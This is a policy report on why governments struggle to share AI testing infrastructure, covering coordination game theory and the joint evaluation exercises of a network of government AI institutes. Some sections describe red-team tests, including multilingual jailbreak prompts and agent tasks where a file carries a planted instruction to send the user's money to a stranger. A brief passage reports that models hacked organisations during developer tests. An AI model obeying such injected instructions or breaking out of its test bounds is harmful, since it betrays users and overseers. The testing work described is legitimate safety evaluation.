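# Why governments and standards bodies fail to agree on shared AI safety infrastructure

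## The shared infrastructure, the bodies that must agree, and why they may not

Shared AI safety infrastructure consists of evaluation facilities, incident databases and testing standards that several jurisdictions use in common. Governments took up the idea in late 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public body to test advanced AI models. Sharing is attractive because developers offer the same model in many countries, testing it properly takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power, and countries can learn from each other's accidents. But national governments, US states, the European Union and standards organisations have mostly built their own arrangements and then tried, with mixed results, to connect them. Political scientists and economists had identified most of the likely reasons for this long before governments began testing AI models.

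An evaluation facility is the staff, computers and access that a tester needs to find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is an example. Like other AI institutes, it is a government body that tests advanced models. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and gives away its testing software, Inspect. Other governments can share in this work to very different degrees. They can run Inspect, test a model jointly with UK AISI staff, or accept UK AISI's results and run no tests of their own.

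An incident database collects reports of harm that AI systems caused or nearly caused. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, gathers published accounts, many from the press, and anyone can search it. A government can fill gaps in this collection by legally requiring companies to report events that no journalist has heard of.

A testing standard is a written procedure that lets two laboratories test the same system and get comparable results. In 2022 the international bodies ISO and IEC published a specification for measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as "tumour" or "no tumour". Classifier performance is much easier to measure than whether a general-purpose model would help someone build a weapon.

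### The bodies and what they are after

National governments pay for most evaluation facilities. They want early warning of dangerous capabilities and would rather not depend on a foreign government to judge their own security, but they also consider the interests of domestic companies. Banking offers a parallel. According to *Postcrisis Reforms in Banking*, regulators weigh spillovers and the burden of adjusting their own rules before deciding whether to promote, resist or ignore a common international standard. After the financial crisis, they agreed on standards for capital, liquidity and the winding-up of failing banks, but not on how banks should be structured. If AI is similar, the same government may well lead on one piece of infrastructure and obstruct another.

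Aims also change with administrations. Tech Policy Press' *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* describes the move in American policy from "AI Safety" to "AI Security", which risks sidelining fairness and bias and so causes friction with partners who care about both. Two governments can agree to test models together and still disagree about what the tests should cover.

States and regional bodies write laws that create reporting duties and a demand for standards. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that make room for federal standards. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a developer will be able to satisfy key state duties by following qualifying federal standards, provided these are substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter. On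 the firm's reading, the three states want to keep a role for their own oversight while allowing for a national standard, and the clauses also make preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, less likely. The European Union legislates for 27 countries and wants a product that is lawful in one of them to be lawful in all. Its members have succeeded in sharing rules, but the bloc is also large enough to manage without anyone else.

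Standards bodies write the technical documents. ISO and IEC work internationally, CEN and CENELEC work for Europe (their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards for the EU AI Act), and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. They seek consensus among their participants and wide use of the documents. Much of this work is engineering, but Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, who summarise their research in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), treat it as a political process conducted in technical language. They hold that influence in international standard-setting depends less on a country's economic weight than on how well its interested parties organise at home. A large country whose companies and agencies have no common position can lose to a smaller, better-prepared one.

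### When each side prefers its own version

A coordination failure occurs when parties fail to settle on an available agreement that all of them would have preferred to the outcome they got. In standard-setting, the most familiar cause is that everyone wants a common standard but each side wants it to be its own.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, called this a dilemma of common aversions. The parties want to avoid the same outcome but may prefer different ways of avoiding it. In one of his examples, once neighbouring railways share a gauge, a company that lays track to another width can't run its trains on the others' lines, so nobody needs to police the agreement. The railways argue over whose gauge to use before they agree. A party that breaks away does so openly, to force the others towards the version it prefers.

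A game with invented payoffs shows how two parties who both want to agree can fail to. Governments A and B each have a testing standard. Each can keep its own or adopt the other's, and they choose at the same time. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps its own | B adopts A's |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| **A adopts B's** | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both sides do better by agreeing on either standard than by keeping separate ones. The zeros represent the case in which each government switches to the other's method, so the two still do not match.

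Agreeing on A's standard and agreeing on B's are both stable outcomes, and the payoffs in the table don't determine which one the two sides will reach. Suppose that neither side knows whether the other will concede. Let *p* be the probability that the other side keeps its own standard. A government's expected payoff is then 1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*, if it keeps its own standard, and 2*p* if it adopts the other's. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8. In what game theorists call the mixed equilibrium, each side keeps its own standard with probability 0.8, and neither can gain by behaving differently. Both then keep their own 64% of the time and both switch 4% of the time, so they fail to match in 68% of cases. The average payoff is 1.6 each, less than the 2 that the side giving way would get under an agreement.

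Talking helps only if it settles who concedes, and that depends on each party's outside option, meaning what it gets if it keeps its own arrangement. In the table this is worth 1. If, after some years, each government has trained staff, bought equipment and written laws around its own method, the outside option might be worth 2.5. Adopting the other side's standard is still worth 2, so neither will do it without compensation. The government whose standard wins must give the other at least 0.5 to bring it up to 2.5, and can give up at most 1.5 before its own 4 drops below 2.5. Any compensation in that range leaves both at least as well off as they would be with separate arrangements. It need not be money, and might instead be the right to host the secretariat or the adoption of the other side's version of the next standard. Once separate arrangements are worth more than 3 to each government,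 no compensation can suffice, because agreement produces only 6 in total and two separate systems produce more.

Delay can make a once-possible agreement impossible. Tech Policy Press' *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* cites the International Telegraph Convention of 1865 as a success. Delegates from twenty nations agreed on common standards while the technology was still spreading and before incompatible systems had become entrenched. CEIMIA's *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) warns that AI standards may instead become irreconcilable, or reconcilable only through expensive retrofitting by companies and governments.

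Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power*, looked at radio, telecommunications and satellite remote sensing and found that states disagreed over which of several efficient arrangements to choose. (These arrangements form the Pareto frontier, along which one party can gain only if another loses.) Outcomes followed the interests and relative power of the states involved. Where power was lopsided and states shared no basic principles, they formed no regime. This fits poorly with Büthe and Mattli's emphasis on domestic organisation, though the two can be reconciled if power determines whether governments need a common arrangement and preparation determines what the committee writes down. In the payoff example, power is a good outside option. If A can do well alone and B cannot, only A can credibly threaten to walk away.

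Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected to sorting whole policy areas into games of this kind. He argued that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, the parties first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then have to enforce the one they choose. Bargaining takes time, and each side hides how little it would accept. When the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce because cheats can expect retaliation, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms because good terms are worth more.

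The payoffs above show the size of this effect. Suppose separate standards are worth 1 a year, and a government can concede now or wait a year and concede then if the other side has not. If the agreed standard will last two years from today, waiting is worthwhile only when the other side is more than 50% likely to give in first. If it will last ten years, a chance of more than one in eighteen is enough. Officials who believe they are writing permanent rules for AI therefore have a strong reason to hold out.

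### When the result depends on the weakest contributor

Some shared arrangements are only as good as their least careful member. If several AI institutes exchange confidential test results and one of them leaks, developers may stop giving access to any of them, however well the others guard their files. The institutes in this example agree on whose version of the arrangement to adopt, and they all want every member to be careful. But care costs money, and that money is wasted if even one member is careless.

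Stein thought that two parties in roughly this position needed no special institution, because as long as each knew what the other preferred, both would settle on the outcome they liked best. The best-known experimental evidence, from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), suggests that this is true for groups of two but not for groups of fifteen. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. The subjects were undergraduates at Texas A&M University. In each round, every group member picked an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the experimenters then announced the lowest number picked. Each subject earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times his or her own effort.

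Each subject earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A subject who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. The best outcome for the group, everyone choosing 7, was also the best for each member, so nobody had a reason to switch once they reached it.

In groups of 14 to 16, the students' choices varied widely at first, but within ten rounds 72% of them had dropped to the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and 84% immediately chose the maximum, which rules out the explanation that they had not understood the game. When effort cost 10 cents a unit again, 84% were choosing the lowest effort within five rounds, even though nearly all of them had been choosing 7, the maximum, in the free rounds just before.

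Some of the same students then played in pairs under the same payoff rule. In pairs that stayed together, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. Evidently, a small group was not enough without repeated play with the same partner.

Size does so much damage because each player has to rely on everyone else in the group. If the only choices were 7 and 1, choosing 7 would be the better bet when the chance that all the others choose 7 exceeds one half. In a pair, that takes a little more than 50% confidence in one person, but in a group of fifteen it takes about 95% confidence in each of the fourteen others, assuming that they choose independently. Few people have that much confidence in fourteen strangers, who are each making the same calculation.

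These results don't apply directly to governments. Ministers and officials can talk before they act, which the students could not. They can also pay a struggling member's costs or leave a careless one out. Their stakes are unequal, and their ministries and legislatures take months to decide. Economists also disagree about how typical such failures are even in the laboratory. The experiment does show that a group can fail to reach a result every member wants, even when all of them fully understand their shared interest. It also gives some reason to doubt that publicity is enough to prevent this, because the outcome seems to have been much the same in the few sessions where the experimenters announced every subject's choice. The experiment doesn't provide a usable estimate of how likely a group of ten governments is to sink to its lowest common level.

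### When one side can use what another pays for

Free riding is the third way to fail, and here the parties' interests do conflict. Suppose a new test for a dangerous capability costs 3 to develop and is worth 1 to each of five governments. Together they gain 5, so the test is worth developing, but no government will develop it alone, since it would spend 3 to gain 1. If all five split the cost equally, each pays 0.6 and comes out 0.4 ahead. A government that declines to pay and reads the published results while the others fund the test comes out 1 ahead. Stein calls this a dilemma of common interests, because everyone prefers joint effort to no effort but each is tempted to leave the effort to the others. An agreement to share the cost therefore has to define what counts as contributing and give members a way to detect who has not contributed.

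Mengesha (2026) applies the argument to preparations for AI accidents in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The benefits spread across society, while the costs fall on whoever slows down development or pays for standby capacity, so companies and governments invest too little. He writes mainly about developers' own safety policies, so the case for shared public facilities has to be made by analogy. But one finding he borrows from climate research seems to carry over well. In experiments where a group must contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe, contributions collapse if the players do not know where the danger point lies, even when they would all prefer to cooperate. The comparable danger points for AI are also unknown.

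Shared infrastructure sometimes gets built despite free riding. If one of the five governments valued the test at 4, it would pay the whole cost and the others would use the result. Free testing software roughly fits this pattern, since a foreign institute that runs Inspect takes nothing away from the British one. But the country that pays also decides what to build, and it can stop paying. Owners can limit free riding when they can exclude outsiders, for example by sharing confidential results only with contributors. They can hardly do this with a public warning, and a warning sent only to paying members would be a poor safety measure.

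The three problems call for different remedies. Inspectors are of little use when two sides cannot agree on which standard to adopt but would both follow either one once it was chosen, and a fair compromise on wording will not get anyone to pay for the work. Most projects face more than one of these problems. The members of a common incident database must first agree on which events count, and each will prefer the definition already in its own law. They then need every member to protect what companies report in confidence, and someone to fund the staff who read the reports.

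### When refusing is reasonable

Refusing to share is sometimes the right choice. In the example above, two governments are right to keep their own standards if each gets more than 3 from separate systems. Partnership on AI's *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency* (2024) makes the general point that interoperability, the ability of different systems of rules to work together, should not be a goal in itself.

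The best argument for several independent systems is that tests are fallible. If a test misses a dangerous capability one time in five, two institutes with unrelated methods will both miss it one time in twenty-five. If both use the same test, the second run adds very little because it has the same weaknesses. Developers also have more reason to train their models to pass a single common test without making them any safer. However, independent tests produce more false alarms. If each test raises a false alarm one time in ten, a developer who faces two unrelated tests will get at least one false alarm almost twice as often as a developer who faces one.

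Variety in national rules is also useful while nobody knows which approach is right. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* presents the differences between the EU's risk-based law and the sector-by-sector rules of the United States and Japan as examples of policy innovation, although it also calls the field immature and fragmented. Self-government is another reason for variety, since countries differ over which harms matter most. Lawfare describes interoperable legal frameworks that would let countries pursue common goals while keeping some of their regulatory autonomy. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) likewise says that interoperability does not require identical rules everywhere. It favours harmonisation and mutual recognition, in which each government accepts tests or certificates issued in the others.

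*The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that fragmented rules and standards make it increasingly difficult and expensive to offer an AI system worldwide. Fragmentation also harms safety, which defenders of variety tend to overlook. Two independent tests can correct each other only if someone can compare their results, and two incident databases can reveal a common pattern only if a reader can tell when they describe the same kind of event. There is a strong case for diverse tests but a weak one for diverse reporting formats, because independent judgement is compatible with a shared vocabulary and shared formats and gets much of its value from them.

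A reasoned refusal and a failed negotiation can look identical from outside, because both end with no agreement and with officials on each side explaining that their own system is better. Some officials believe this, while others are bargaining, and Fearon's point about hidden minimum terms applies to those who are bargaining. What officials say is therefore weak evidence either way. How a government responds when the terms improve is better evidence. If it turns down a shared system even when the others offer to adopt its version or pay its costs, it probably does prefer to be alone. If it takes two years to sign a text that it could have had at the start, the delay was a coordination failure.

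## The international network of government AI testing institutes

Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, try to share their testing of AI models through a network of their AI institutes. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, announced it in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul. Its founding document is the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. The members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists the other initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya,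 South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

Signing the Seoul Statement did not guarantee a place in the network. Italy and Germany had signed it and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), but in September 2024 Raimondo and US Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would be the final member for the time being.

The Network is based on a statement of intent rather than a treaty, and little else seems to bind its members. Its announcements of December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 mention no common budget, permanent secretariat or voting rule. At the launch, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million in funding, but this was for research on synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), not for running the Network. One member organises the Network's work. The United States did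 this first, as chair, and the United Kingdom has done it since December 2025, with the more modest title of coordinator.

A loose network like this is quick to set up because no parliament has to ratify it. But nobody can require a member to run a test, pay for one or accept another member's result, and a government that loses interest can remain a member without contributing.

Shortly before the launch, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to choose urgent topics on which they could achieve more together than separately. It particularly suggested seeking consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The members chose synthetic content, the testing of foundation models (large general-purpose models) and risk assessment. The testing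 work led to three published joint exercises.

### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B. Its developer, Meta, had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so nobody needed special access. The institutes used public question sets that leading models already answered well, because they wanted to learn about the testing procedure and not about the model. One set, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. Another, SQuAD2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores, in per cent:

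| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The three institutes had tried to run GSM8K the same way. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before answering, and Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples. Yet Singapore first measured an error rate of 10.1%, almost three times the American 3.6%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to the maximum length they allowed for an answer and the program that picked the final answer out of the text. If the limit cuts the model off mid-calculation, or the program overlooks a correct number, the model gets no credit. After they fixed this, Singapore and the United States were 0.2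 percentage points apart.

The 9.4-point gap between the American and British F1 scores on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause, which was how much effort each team put into prompting the model. (F1 combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it gives.) The American team let the model reason first and spent time improving its instructions. The British team gave plain instructions with no examples, and Singapore gave plain instructions with four. None of the teams had made a mistake, so debugging can't close the gap. The institutes would have to agree on how much effort a tester should make, but in the pilot they only discussed the trade-offs and reported the range of scores.

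The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages, using worked examples in English. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, and the members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

The next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. Singapore led this part with Japan. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The members translated up to 699 English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran them on two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Institute staff then read the responses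 in the languages they knew.

They judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly worse than English, and all were within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The overall difference between French and English was only about 1%, but both models resisted jailbreaking 8 to 10 points better in English and handled one set of privacy questions 6 to 8 points better in French. In Japan's own run, jailbreaking-type attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

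Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. The Canadian team translated prompts into Cantonese for readers in Hong Kong but judged the responses by Canadian law, with immigrants from Hong Kong in mind. One prompt about infringing copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless. The team advised the Network to consider local law and culture when choosing prompts for the next exercise.

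Scoring was a bigger problem. Reading thousands of responses takes time, so testers often have another language model grade them, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with the human readers and found that the two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. For instance, one user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. One model explained what condition the hair had to be in and recommended seeing a lawyer, and the judge accepted this response although the human reader did not.

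Such disagreements can change a test's result. In the Japanese team's test, human readers found 81 of 400 responses from one model unacceptable, while the automated judge found 41. For the other model, the numbers were 30 and 11. The second model ranks as safer by both methods, so the judge might be enough for a tester who only wants to compare models. But if a regulator allowed at most 15% unacceptable responses, the first model would fail on the human count, with 20%, and pass on the automated one, with 10%. The human count is also open to doubt. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again. The Japanese readers could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have brought the two counts closer together than they would otherwise have been.

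Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own computers to see whether the set-up affected the results, but the headline findings do not include a comparison with Singapore's runs. The figures for the ten languages are therefore shared mainly in the sense that one institute produced them and the others helped interpret them.

The United Kingdom meanwhile led tests of hacking ability. It ran Mistral Large ten times on each of 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and ten times on each of 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. This time the members agreed on the prompts and software before testing began. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this made the review afterwards shorter than in the pilot. But because the UK ran these tests alone, the tests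 can't show that two institutes would now get the same results.

### Agents

In July 2025 the Network turned to testing agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as a file reader or an email account. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used simulated tools and had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, while in others the request is innocent but a file that the agent opens contains a planted instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger.

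On average, the larger of two unnamed models behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller in about 23%. These rates are far below those for conversation in the previous exercise, though the models and topics also differed. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight points, so small differences between languages mean little.

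Testing agents also made every known difficulty worse. Translators now had to deal with program code, and if they translated a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail. Human readers disagreed with the automated judges more often than before, in 15 to 36% of cases for one judge and 23 to 41% for the other, and disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Some of the disagreement came from real uncertainty about what counts as safe, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

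The UK led the part on hacking, which systematically studied the effect of test settings. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from the same baseline on two further models, and then each changed different settings. One was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on 79 tasks by 39% but had little effect on the other's. Korea, working on the fraud and leak tasks, varied temperature between 0 and 1 for a third model and found no significant change in how safely it behaved. A rule such as "always test at temperature 0.7" would therefore make results look comparable while still putting some models at a disadvantage.

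Other settings mattered less than the pilot would suggest. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), hardly helped. This is consistent with the pilot if a limit matters only when it stops a model from finishing something it could otherwise do. Singapore's 2024 limit apparently did that, whereas the 2025 agents had stopped benefiting from extra tokens before they reached one million. A tester usually can't know beforehand whether a limit will affect the results.

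Seah and colleagues also found faults in the tests. The instructions for one task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used the task would underestimate the model in the same way, so agreement between institutes is reassuring only if they have checked the test.

### Who does the work

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. Singapore and the United Kingdom led part of all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two. Canada and Kenya translated, marked responses and analysed results, but the reports don't mention either of them running a model. Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, and Singapore ran and scored them on its own platform.

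Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, because otherwise a country can contribute for years without becoming able to test anything by itself. However, sharing is supposed to save ten institutes from buying the same computers, and a Kenyan team may do more good by writing tasks nobody else would think of. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports can't settle this, because a member may have chosen its role or had no alternative. Dividing the work this way also depends on the institutes that run the models continuing to take part. The United States, one of the three members that led the pilot, was no longer taking part by July 2025. The hacking tests still used a version of the 40 tasks that the American institute had written and published, which other members can keep using at least until the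 tasks need updating. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the one in July 2025.

### Different mandates and a new name

Institutes can test the same model competently and still choose different settings, partly because they have different purposes. The EU's AI Office is a regulator that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it needs results that will hold up if a company disputes them. The British institute has no such power and works mainly on threats to national security, which gives it reason to find out the worst a model can do and sometimes to keep its method secret. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, explains that Australia has relied on researchers, including those at the national science agency's Data61 unit and the University of New South Wales.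 Governments that mainly want businesses to adopt AI have more use for tests of ordinary performance.

Two of the most important mandates changed in 2025. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as weapons and cyber-attacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks include being industry's main contact in government and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The EU's regulator is therefore supposed to develop common methods in the Network with an institute whose government has told it to resist the kind of rules the regulator enforces.

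In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a "re-focus" that reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade news service MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

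On one reading, the members were retreating from safety. Only a week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, pointed to concerns about the American institute's future and to signs that Britain would not require developers to submit their models for testing. Both institutes were later renamed. The British announcement of December 2025 mentions public trust, AI adoption, new jobs and business opportunities, but no specific danger from AI. Of the three topics chosen in San Francisco, the Network's 2026 posts discuss only testing at length. They do not mention synthetic content or a joint method of risk assessment.

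On the other reading, the members kept what they could all agree on. The joint exercises had been about methods from the start. In November 2024, when "safety" was still in the network's name, the pilot's organisers wrote that they were not trying to produce new safety results. The new name describes this work quite accurately. It also lets the United States remain a member under an administration that dislikes the word "safety", and the country was still listed as a member in July 2026.

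The second reading explains the Network's work better, because the exercises would have looked much the same under either name. But even if nobody meant the narrower focus as a retreat, a body that only discusses how to measure has no agreed view on which results should worry its members, and therefore no shared basis for acting on them.

### The documents of 2026

In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which summarises what the network's members had agreed in San Diego and since. Seven of its eight points are that testers should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check transcripts for errors, state how uncertain their results are, consider different languages and cultures, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings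 clear to non-specialists. The remaining point is that testers should aim for either the model's best performance or its performance in realistic use, depending on their purpose. The American and British results on SQuAD2.0 had differed because of this choice. The advice is sensible, but it means that both institutes had been right, and that two members who follow it can still publish very different scores.

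The summary also lists five questions on which the discussions had produced no settled answer:

- whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the thing being measured could lead to harm
- what testers should do first when money and staff are short
- which methods and results they should publish and which they should withhold
- how flexible a template for reports should be
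- how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, and not just the model inside it

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, at a meeting in Seoul. It offers guidance to third-party evaluators, which test models they did not develop, and complements a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, choose settings and scoring rules that make results comparable, find a model's best performance, keep logs, and correct errors. Most of these subjects had caused trouble in the pilot twenty months earlier. In the announcement, no member promises to use the guidance or to accept a result obtained with it.

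Three members wrote their own papers answering open questions. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. France recommended first identifying the decision a test is meant to inform, then running quick tests to see whether longer ones are worthwhile. These papers may well persuade the other institutes, but they are national contributions, not joint positions.

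The announcement lists no paper on risk models or report templates. The lack of one on templates is more surprising, because the members agreed in February that templates help, and each institute could keep its own tests while using a common template. However, a template flexible enough for every kind of evaluation may leave out the details needed to compare results.

### Whether common methods have produced common results

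In 2024, two institutes closed a 6.5-point gap between their scores on a mathematics benchmark by reading each other's code. This is the best evidence so far that institutes can reconcile their test results. Closing the gap took weekly meetings and complete openness, even though the model was published and the subject was harmless. Institutes would find it much harder to be so open about tests for biological weapons, or about an unreleased model that only some of them can access.

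In the later exercises, the members agreed on more beforehand, but they also divided the work so that one institute usually produced the main results. They learned a great deal about why scores vary, but they did not test whether their common methods work when different institutes use them. In such a test, several institutes would follow the same written instructions, examine the same model without consulting each other, and publish all the results side by side. Laboratories in other fields do this routinely. It would need few resources compared with the exercises the Network has already run, and the July 2026 document now provides instructions to try out.

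Until someone does this, a government that receives a score from another member's institute has good reason to ask for the code, settings and transcripts before relying on the score. The need is greatest for agents, which the members have chosen as the main subject of their next guidance. In the July 2025 exercise, even the better of the two automated judges disagreed with human readers in at least 15% of cases in every language.

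## Which governments get to test the most capable models

The Network's first two exercises used models with published weights, which any member could have downloaded. The developers of the most capable models keep the weights private and decide who may use a model before release. For most of 2026, the British government was the only one outside the United States known to get such early access regularly, and it nearly lost that access in September.

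### What a tester needs

In July 2026 the EU adopted rules on how it may examine general-purpose models. The rules also serve as a list of what a thorough tester would want from a developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask to use a model through an API, a connection that lets its programs send the model questions and receive answers. The Commission can also ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, and the means to inspect and change the system while it is running. If necessary, it can demand the same access as the developer's own employees. It can set a minimum speed, since a slow connection could make a long test impractical, and it can have the developer switch off its logs so that the company doesn't learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

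Testers who want to know the worst a model can do also need a version without its safeguards, because they can't tell from the public version alone whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing. UK AISI had such versions when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, both models broke into a well-defended simulated company network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

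Computing power is fairly easy to share because money can buy it, and a tester who uses an API runs the model on the developer's machines. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* reports that one successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The test is harder to replace. UK AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, when building its harder networks, and had planned to use this one for several months.

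Governments could copy such tests for one another, but every copy makes it more likely that the contents will reach a developer or an attacker. Secure rooms and cleared staff are even harder to share. The rooms have to contain the model as well as keep intruders out. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Governments also vet their own staff and generally trust only close intelligence partners to do it for them. They can therefore share testing software, methods and general findings quite freely, while guarding early access, secret tests and details of weaknesses that an attacker could use.

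### Agreement, legal power and partners

UK AISI relies on developers' consent to test their models. In late 2024, developers let it and its American counterpart jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. For Claude, the two institutes ran separate but complementary tests and gave Anthropic their findings before release. They needed only a developer willing to give them both access, so they could do this without a shared facility.

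CAISI, the American institute, also works through agreements with developers, but its government has more ways to pressure them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release. The White House had reportedly considered 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. OpenAI also reportedly limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. A company that can lose federal contracts or the right to export its product has good reasons to agree to such requests, and the British government has no comparable power over American developers.

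The European Commission has had legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Article 92* of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to examine a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, or to check whether the provider is complying with the Act when the documents the office has obtained are not enough. The office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can fine a provider that refuses access.

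So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August). Some of the questions concerned security and independent testing, and the AI Office can go on to an evaluation if the answers are inadequate. Public accounts don't make clear whether it has ordered access to any model yet.

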